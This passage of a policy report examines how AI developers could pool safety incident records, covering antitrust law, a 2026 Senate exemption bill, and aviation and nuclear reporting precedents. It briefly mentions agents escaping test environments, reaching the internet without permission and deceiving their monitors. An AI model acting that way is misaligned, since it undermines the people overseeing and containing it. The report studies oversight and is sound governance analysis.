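| No firm supplies more than 25% of any statistic, by weight | Probably not, if the statistic is weighted by use or by test runs |
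| Recipients can't identify any one firm's figures | Hard to guarantee with so few members |

The three-month age limit would do the most damage. Urgent warnings would be useless by the time developers could share them. Anthropic has recently averaged 70 days between Opus releases, so three months is about 1.3 releases. A lesson that loses half its value with each release would keep only 41% of it after the wait, although one that loses 5% would keep 94%.

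Failing these tests would not have made a pool illegal, only subject to closer review. The safe zone was for exchanges of prices and costs, the most sensitive information companies can share. A count of agents that escaped from test environments reveals much less about what a company plans to charge.

The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors had two more safe zones. One covered groups with no more than 20% of a market, a share the Forum's members would certainly exceed in the United States. The other covered joint research if at least three independent rivals could do comparable work. SpaceX's AI division and several Chinese developers might have satisfied that condition. Neither zone protected agreements that are illegal in themselves.

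The agencies have since withdrawn all of these assurances. The Justice Department withdrew the health care terms in February 2023, the FTC did the same that July, and both withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024. They were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In the meantime, companies have to rely on court decisions and their own lawyers' judgment.

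### When the fix is to wait

Aviation's pools and consortia produced fixes such as a new approach path at Denver, better terrain warnings and extra crew training. These cost money, but airlines could keep selling the same seats. When safety required grounding the 737 MAX in March 2019, the FAA ordered it, so US carriers didn't have to agree among themselves to stop flying the plane.

AI developers might want to delay releasing a new type of model until they have tested a safeguard for it. A company that does this alone breaks no antitrust law but may lose its lead. If several companies agree to wait, none loses ground to the others, but all their customers wait longer for a better product. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that coordinated limits on release could resemble a restraint on output and so might be illegal in themselves.

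Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defense. In 1978, a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court replied that the rule of reason concerns effects on competition, and that courts may not consider whether competition itself is bad. Developers could defend a data pool by arguing that it benefits competition by helping them make better products. An agreed delay would be harder to defend, since its purpose is to keep a product off the market.

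Enforcers also have reason to be wary of rivals who cooperate for the public good. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest US carmakers of using a joint program on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting the allegation.

Antitrust law therefore interferes much more with adopting a fix, the last step of pooling, than with handing over records. A pool can reduce the problem by reporting what it has learned and leaving each member to decide what to do, as drug companies do with their pooled toxicology data. This works for a fix such as cutting off a test machine's internet access, which barely disadvantages a company even if its rivals don't follow, but not for a fix that companies will adopt only if their rivals do.

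### The conversations that members avoided

The best evidence that antitrust law has kept developers from talking is the testimony that Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave to a House subcommittee in June 2026. In remarks quoted by Just Security, he said that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (copying a model by training on its outputs), and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

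Rivalry does not easily explain this silence, because the victims of distillation would all gain from stopping it. Members have a plausible legal reason to be more nervous about countering distillation than about identifying it. If they agreed to cut off the same suspected customers, a court might treat this as a group boycott, another kind of agreement that can be illegal in itself. In the written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

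The testimony is limited evidence about a safety data pool because it concerns theft by outsiders rather than accidents, and because the Forum's members would benefit from looser rules. The members were also sharing information about jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities under the same antitrust law, so the law did not prevent all sharing.

According to Just Security, an engineer who finds a flaw that may affect a rival's model needs to call the rival quickly, but a company lawyer may need a long time to judge whether the call is legal. Just Security cites a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious legal teams would not allow much contact between ordinary employees of different companies. Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion in advance, but the answer often takes months.

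### The bill introduced in July 2026

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would exempt developers from antitrust law when they exchange information and assistance about certain AI risks, or agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, alongside a House version, also from one member of each party.

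The bill covers the potential for AI to do any of six things:

1. Be stolen, copied or weaponized by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security.
2. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. Disrupt critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
4. Substantially weaken people's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down.
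5. Improve itself, or help AI improve itself, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
6. Be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Because the bill refers to potential harm, records of near misses could qualify. A report of an agent escaping from a test environment would fit the fourth category well. Many routine records, such as those of a chatbot inventing facts or an agent taking a harmless shortcut, would not fit any category. A pool that wanted the bill's protection would have to sort its records or take a legal risk on the minor ones, the kind airlines collect in bulk.

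A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could have another purpose. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. The information-sharing part of the exemption would not protect price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

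Under the bill, the companies would have to send the Justice Department's antitrust chief a written notice describing the risk and the proposed limits before coordinating a delay. They would not need the department's approval, and the bill sets no waiting period. The department would have to keep the notice from the public. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the plan if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the plan seemed likely to increase the covered risks overall.

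The burden of proof makes the exemption harder to abuse, but it also makes companies less sure they are protected. Under the old safe zone, a lawyer could count contributors and check dates before the companies exchanged anything, whereas under the bill a company might find out whether it had been protected only after a lawsuit. The company could struggle to prove its purpose, since a delay that gives one company time to test its safeguards could also give another time to catch up.

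The sponsors had already filed an earlier version of the exemption as an amendment to the annual defense bill, according to the Congressional Record for July 13, 2026. That version protected exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, whereas the later bill explicitly protects agreements to delay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still discussing an exemption as something Congress might create.

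### The precedent from computer security

Companies once also cited antitrust risk as a reason not to share news of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing of this kind. Just Security argues that this statement was not enough, because it couldn't bind private plaintiffs or settle claims under state law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then made it lawful under the antitrust laws for private companies to exchange cyber threat information and help one another for cybersecurity purposes. Just Security says the Act may have changed little about what was legal, but made it much clearer what the law allowed.

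The 2026 bill borrows heavily from the 2015 law but also covers agreements to delay releasing models. The 2015 law is a good precedent for sharing AI safety records but a poor one for delaying releases, because software companies that learn of a flaw usually repair it and don't need their rivals to stop selling anything. Congress also let the law lapse in October 2025 and revived it only for a short period that November, so companies cannot assume that such protection will last as long as a data pool.

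### Safety cooperation or collusion?

The Just Security article is by people who helped develop the bill through the Law Reform Institute, which endorsed it. Google is the only member of the Frontier Model Forum on the list of endorsers that Senator Adam Schiff's office published in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Supporters argue that some risks affect every developer and that the bill keeps the usual penalties for collusion.

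Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another thought Congress might write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, while agencies can revise guidance more easily. The question did not cover sharing incident records, so the answers are weak evidence against a narrower exemption for a data pool.

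Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The suspicion is reasonable, because the leading developers would benefit from a slower race that preserved their lead, but it applies much less to a pool that only collects incident reports.

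On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would give subscribers less for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

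The plaintiffs must show there was an agreement, and public statements of support may not amount to one. They accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their complaint is therefore about companies slowing down together, which is very different from sharing safety records. Still, the case supports Just Security's point that private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies say. The 2026 bill would probably not have protected an agreement made in public posts, because it would have required the companies to notify the Justice Department first.

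Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

### How much of the silence is legal?

Successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing a case can change a company's decision. Let q be that chance and H the customers' loss. Using the earlier terms, where d × L is the yearly benefit of preventing a rival's accident and C is the value of the lead a company gives up, sharing a fix now pays only if

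d × L > C + 3qH.

Legal risk is most likely to change a company's decision when sharing would otherwise bring only a small gain. Suppose H is $1 billion and q is 4%. The legal risk then adds $120 million to the cost of sharing. In the earlier example, a company that would lose $20 billion from a rival's accident gained $100 million by sharing a fix, and the legal risk turns that gain into a loss of $20 million. A company that would lose only $5 billion from the accident would lose $200 million by sharing even without the legal risk, so removing that risk wouldn't change its decision. Two companies that would each gain $700 million by trading fixes would go ahead unless the chance of losing in court was above 23%.

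Antitrust law is a good explanation for why developers have not discussed how to counter distillation, but a poor one for why they exchange so few routine records. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and four rival developers gave METR non-public information in 2026, all without an antitrust exemption. The law also had nothing to do with OpenAI's decision to let a test continue after an alert in June, or with the seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident.

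Legal protection would not guarantee that developers share safety data. Sharing through the US government's automated threat exchange collapsed while the 2015 law was in force, although one federal agency caused much of the decline. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the 2026 bill, told Senator Adam Schiff's office that companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they can coordinate without legal risk.

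Developers can test that excuse without waiting for Congress. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. For example, they can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. In 2000 the department told an electricity research group that it would not challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about computer security. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. In July 2020 the department cleared a plan by six drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments.

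Such a letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and even a quick one would come too late for an engineer with an urgent warning. But developers setting up a standing pool would need to ask only once, before it opens, so they could tolerate a wait of several months.

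## Who could receive the reports and protect those who report?

By late 2026, AI developers could report safety incidents to state agencies, the European Commission, one another or an outside evaluator. Pilots can report to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the agency that does have that power promises leniency to those who report. None of the AI channels offered this combination. Lawmakers could create it for AI, but deciding how much protection to give a company that profits from the risk it reports is harder.

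### How aviation divides the work

The FAA makes the rules and can fine airlines or suspend a pilot's license. NASA collects pilots' confidential reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), a role it took on after the FAA's own program failed in 1975. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes once clipping the corner of the restricted airspace around a major airport. Another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction, so an order to stay out sounded like permission to enter. Nothing happened, but Accascina reported it to NASA because the same misunderstanding could be dangerous elsewhere.

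In return for reports, the FAA gives up part of its power to punish. Under the current terms, it can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the past five years. Accidents, crimes and cases that show a pilot is unfit to fly don't qualify. NASA returns the part of the form that carries the pilot's name, so the pilot has proof of filing and NASA keeps no record of who reported. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the report itself as evidence, except for information about accidents or crimes.

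Airlines' flight recordings have separate protection. If the FAA has approved an airline's monitoring program, the agency does not use the program's data against the airline or its crews unless the data reveal a crime or a deliberate violation.

The NTSB investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not require them. Airlines and manufacturers help its investigators establish the facts, though their lawyers and insurers may not take part. People who sue for damages can't use the board's final report as evidence, but they can use its investigators' factual findings. An airline that has a crash can therefore still face fines, lawsuits and a damning public report. Aviation's protections mainly cover what people report and record when nobody has been hurt.

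### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

The US nuclear industry relies more on its own members. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation, and much of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. The crew there recovered in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

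In December 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at each plant watching people work. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5, and chief executives have learned one another's grades at a private annual meeting. A bad grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

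Federal law gives each company another reason to care about the others' safety. If the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of every other reactor in the country may have to contribute well over $100 million per reactor. This in effect raises L, the cost to one company of a rival's accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies expected another meltdown anywhere to threaten them all.

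INPO can apply peer pressure but can't close a plant, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect until the NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's managers were not fixing the underlying problems, and its two top executives soon left.

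INPO shares some of its reports with the NRC in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them from a public interest group, partly because the industry had supplied them voluntarily. Despite this confidentiality and repeated inspections, INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors both missed acid damage at Davis-Besse. Workers found in 2002 that the acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

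INPO also had the advantage over AI developers that its members seldom competed for customers. In 1979 most were regulated monopolies with their own territories, so a company lost no sales by helping another run its plant better. INPO survived after some states opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, but its members still sold an identical product. AI developers compete on the systems that peer inspectors would need to study. OpenAI engineers who spent two weeks watching people work at Anthropic would also learn a great deal that had nothing to do with safety. AI inspectors would probably have to come from outside the companies, as METR's do, which would lose some of the expertise and the embarrassment in front of peers that make peer inspection work.

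### Where AI developers can report

The table shows the main arrangements as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement and status | Who receives reports | Who may punish | What protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), operating | CAISI, under voluntary testing agreements | Other agencies | The agreements, and exemptions for trade secrets in public-records law |
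| White House accord, signed in September | A committee of each company's own board | Nobody, for breaking the accord | No legal protection |
| California's SB 53, in force since January | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Exemption from public-records law; protection for whistleblowers; no immunity |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No immunity |
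| The EU's AI Act, with fines possible since August | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Officials' duty of confidentiality; no immunity |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), published as a draft in August | A neutral body with members from across the industry | Regulators, but not SAFE | Confidentiality; no immunity |
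| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), planned | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

CAISI is the US agency closest to filling the role NASA plays in aviation reporting. It has technical staff who test frontier models, and it can't punish anyone. But NASA is separate from the FAA, which enforces aviation rules, while CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls on AI technology. A developer might reasonably wonder who else in the department would see its report.

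The White House accord improves the records inside each company but does not provide for sharing them. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each of the six signatories agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to receive all their reports. The controls are also meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways, as several had done that summer.

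The accord originally had no dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed on December 3 to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

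Trump called the accord morally binding. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they will have. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers such voluntary commitments a step forward in many ways. The accord could help a data pool in one respect, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and could use those meetings to adopt a common format for incident records.

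The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would go further. The plan covers standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that the three companies were working on it. That day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping each other with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

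The companies' model for SAFA is FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and these penalties matter because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals. No law would require companies to join SAFA, and no government agency would oversee it. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without such backing, a company that disliked a SAFA ruling could leave, much as Peach Bottom's managers could ignore INPO until the NRC stepped in.

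The plan's scope is also uncertain. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Some planners think CAISI has too few resources for the testing frontier models need, but they had not settled how CAISI and the new organization would divide the work.

SAFE follows ASRS most closely. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names the NASA program as an example for AI to follow. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other organizations drafted the proposal, which the foundation published for comment on August 4. Organizations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses to SAFE, which would warn anyone affected, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish advice and reusable tests where appropriate.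 The alliance behind it had more than 120 member organizations, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

The draft leaves existing legal and regulatory obligations in place, so SAFE could promise confidentiality but not leniency. Accascina also points out that NASA is a public body with no commercial interest, while participating organizations would run SAFE and governments would observe without any control. Accascina wants SAFE to keep reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, as NASA does through a bulletin that any pilot can read. Otherwise, developers outside the network would keep making mistakes that its members already understand.

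### What the laws require

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws.

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit will be 72 hours. Under the EU's code of practice for these models, the limit ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

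These laws cover few of the events a pool would need. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but probably not an agent that breaks into a company's server during a test without hurting anyone. Most of the summer 2026 incidents would therefore have fallen outside it. California's emergency office must publish anonymous summaries every year from 2027, but the first ones may be short because so few events are reportable.

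The state laws also shield reports from the public better than from enforcers. California's emergency office may pass them to other state agencies and the federal government. The FAA has limited its own use of the reports that pilots make to NASA about their mistakes, but a developer reporting to California has no such assurance.

### The FTC's subpoenas

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation tested how safe it is for AI companies to be candid. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as part of an investigation that began that summer into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is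 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

Both companies had published accounts of their own models attacking real organizations. The FTC has not said that these disclosures prompted the investigation, and it may have had other reasons. But a company lawyer deciding whether to approve the next disclosure will notice that submitting a report voluntarily would not stop the FTC from demanding it.

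Responsibilities are also divided less clearly than in aviation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the December deadlines with the companies, according to Stan. He therefore helps run both a program that encourages companies to look for faults and an agency that is investigating two of those companies. Pilots objected to a similar overlap at the FAA.

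So far there is no sign that the companies have stopped sharing information. In September, after the investigation had started, Anthropic published its search of 481 million transcripts. In October it let METR publish a critical review that Anthropic could have vetoed. These examples are weak evidence about minor events, though, because outsiders can't tell when a company decides not to write a report.

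Computer security suggests one problem to look for. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who deal with data breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report, for fear that someone suing the company would obtain it. If AI companies did the same, it would harm pooling at the second step, before there was a record to share.

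The FTC also has a good argument. Part of its job is to find out whether companies have told their customers the truth, and it could not do that if a company could put evidence out of reach by sending a copy to a data pool. A 2005 law provides a workable compromise in US health care. Hospitals can send analyses of their errors to patient safety organizations, and courts generally can't force anyone to hand over those analyses, but the patient's medical records remain available to courts and regulators. A similar law for AI could protect what a developer writes for the pool and leave the original logs open to subpoena.

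### One system to learn, another to hold companies responsible

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They found that few systems are designed both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies responsible, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A regulator won't learn much from voluntary reports if it fines the companies that submit them. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need several systems, such as a confidential one for learning, like aviation's, and another through which members of the public can prompt an official audit.

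Several systems can also collect more reports than a single system can. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers, including mechanics, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between airliners and wildlife, which estimated that the FAA was learning of 91% of them. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Controllers and their colleagues supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed. Knowledge of AI incidents is similarly scattered among developers, test suppliers, cloud companies and victims. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face had the record of an intrusion, while the model involved was at OpenAI.

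The Frontier Model Forum reached a similar conclusion in its May 2026 brief. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority of a defined event. It warns against letting participation in a sharing forum trigger reporting duties, arguing that companies would then "rationally limit what they share".

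Deadlines in reporting laws could discourage companies from sharing safety data with a pool. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. Suppose a company sends transcripts to the pool, and an analyst there notices that the company's model has been deceiving its monitors in ordinary use. Once the analyst tells the company, it may have discovered a reportable incident, and its lawyers may regret sharing the transcripts. A company that didn't join the pool would have more time, or might never find out.

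A law that excused companies from reporting anything they had shared with a pool would let them hide serious incidents there. Lawmakers could instead require all developers to search their own records for reportable incidents, whether or not they belong to a pool. Joining would then add little to a company's legal burden, and companies could not avoid learning about reportable incidents by staying out.

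The Frontier Model Forum also complains that short deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports. Anthropic's case supports this, since by September the company had changed its July explanation of its incidents. A single report after 15 days would have contained only the first explanation. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are meant to submit a quick initial report and update it later, which seems better than extending the deadline for the first report.

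### Should a company get a pilot's immunity?

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted with good reason that lawmakers or voters would offer AI companies the deal that pilots get. A pilot usually gains nothing from a mistake and would die in the same crash as the passengers, whereas an AI company can profit from skipping a test, and other people would suffer most of the harm. Immunity could therefore reward the company for the decision that caused the incident.

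Flores also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar whether or not its pilot reports anything, while the public learned of the summer's AI incidents only when companies chose to disclose them.

Copying aviation's terms would protect companies less than these objections assume. The FAA excuses only inadvertent violations, so under the same rule a developer that knowingly released a model without a required test would get no protection. The FAA can also punish conduct that it learns about from a source other than the report.

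Aviation has a separate program for companies. An airline that tells the FAA about its own violation can avoid a fine if the violation was inadvertent, the FAA did not already know of it, and the airline stops it immediately and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used this program to disclose that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. It should have stopped flying them until it had done the checks, but an FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline let the aircraft make another 1,451 flights. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. Mechanics found cracks in six of the aircraft, and Southwest eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. The program depended on a regulator willing to enforce its conditions, and AI developers have no regulator that knows them as well as the FAA knows airlines.

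Full immunity may not be necessary anyway. Suppose that a regulator has a chance k of discovering an incident that a company keeps quiet about, and would then fine it F. Silence costs the company kF on average, so it gains by reporting if the fine for a reported incident, R, is lower:

R < kF.

If the chance of being caught (k) is 10% and the fine (F) is $100 million, a company that stays silent pays $10 million on average. A $9 million fine for companies that report would be enough to make them come forward, and would weaken the deterrent by only a tenth. Immunity would also make them come forward, but would remove the deterrent completely. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the general argument in 1994.

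The better the regulator is at finding incidents, the less leniency it needs to offer. If outside auditors raised k to 60%, companies would report even if reporting cost them $59 million. This is a reason to have both the accord's auditors and a data pool, provided the auditors' findings reach someone who can act on them. At present, the findings go to the company's own board.

The calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which may worry developers more than fines. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a discount would hardly influence companies this large. Confidentiality could therefore matter more to them than leniency, and it still leaves a regulator free to punish violations it discovers itself.

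The closest equivalent of a pilot is an engineer at an AI company, rather than the company itself. Under a system like ASRS, someone on the OpenAI team that first saw agents reaching the internet without permission could have told an outside body without risking their job or a lawsuit over trade secrets. California already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but a whistleblower has to accuse someone, while a pilot only has to describe what happened. Lawmakers could give engineers the same protection as pilots without giving their employers any immunity.

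## Does rivalry between states rule out a shared pool?

Rivalry between the United States and China probably rules out a single pool of both countries' raw AI records, but they could still exchange warnings and general lessons, as hostile governments and their industries did during the Cold War. A pool limited to American developers would reduce accidents at those companies. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because people who misuse AI could switch to a Chinese model.

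ASIAS developed under one national regulator, the FAA. The drug companies' pools had members from several countries, but those countries were on good terms. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, whose governments both treat AI as a source of military and economic power. Their rivalry mainly threatens the third step of pooling, handing records over safely, because a record that is safe to give a commercial rival may be dangerous to give a military one.

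### Sharing against China

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American companies, and some of their cooperation is aimed at China. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese attempts to copy their models through distillation. They planned to detect such attempts and report them publicly, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD. In early 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying ChatGPT, and in February 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies. The plan seems to have moved slowly, since by June members had not discussed how to counter distillation.

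A common opponent can bring competitors together, and FDD describes the threat from China as turning foes into friends. But it also makes the group harder to expand, because a Chinese developer could hardly join a forum that was collecting evidence against Chinese developers. The US government has sided with the companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

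US export controls are another barrier. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on July 1. The episode showed that the government was willing to treat access to a commercial model as an export.

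Export controls could also apply to a data pool. Under US law, a company exports controlled technology when it shows it to a foreign citizen without permanent US residence, even inside the United States. If officials decided that detailed records of a model's behavior were controlled technology, the pool might need a license before some of its members' engineers could read them. The rules generally don't cover published information, so a pool could avoid much of the problem by publishing its lessons and keeping the records private.

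### How enemies shared accident reports

Even hostile states have exchanged findings from civil aviation accidents for decades. The 1944 Chicago Convention led to the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under ICAO's rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, and they receive the final report. The Soviet Union joined ICAO in 1970, and the People's Republic of China began taking part a few years later.

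The convention applies only to civil aircraft, so governments could share findings about airliners and keep their military aircraft secret. An accident report may explain that a crew misread an instrument or that a part cracked, but a rival can't use that to build a better fighter. Each country also benefits from the others' safety, because its citizens fly on foreign airlines and its manufacturers sell aircraft abroad. China has committed to some of CAST's fixes, even though its airlines don't belong to ASIAS and the records behind those fixes stayed in the United States.

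The exchange has worked badly when the facts could embarrass a government. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter killed 269 people when it shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders that autumn, but the government hid them for nine years, so ICAO could not conclude until 1993 that the crew had probably left the autopilot in the wrong mode. Even so, in 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic control centers around the North Pacific so that controllers could warn one another about a stray airliner. The three governments could do this without agreeing on who was to blame for the shooting.

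In a similar case, American investigators helped read the recorders from a China Eastern Boeing 737 that crashed in China in March 2022 with 132 people aboard. In 2025 China's aviation regulator refused a request for its findings, saying that releasing them could endanger national security and social stability. An AI developer's worst incident might be just as embarrassing to its government, so a channel between states could fail when it is most needed.

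### Nuclear operators after Chernobyl

Before Chernobyl, Soviet secrecy kept safety lessons even from Soviet engineers. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods, which should shut a reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Chernobyl used the same family of reactors, but its operators didn't know about the danger. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button on April 26, 1986, this effect probably helped destroy the reactor.

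In May 1989, six months before the Berlin Wall opened, companies from both Cold War blocs that ran nuclear plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow. They exchanged reports of equipment failures and operators' mistakes, visited one another's plants and later began peer reviews modeled on those of INPO, the US industry's private inspectorate. WANO keeps the reviews confidential.

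The members withheld anything to do with nuclear weapons, including the reactors that made plutonium for them. The information they shared had little military use, because the superpowers already had tens of thousands of warheads between them, and knowing how to respond to a stuck valve in a power station doesn't help anyone build more warheads.

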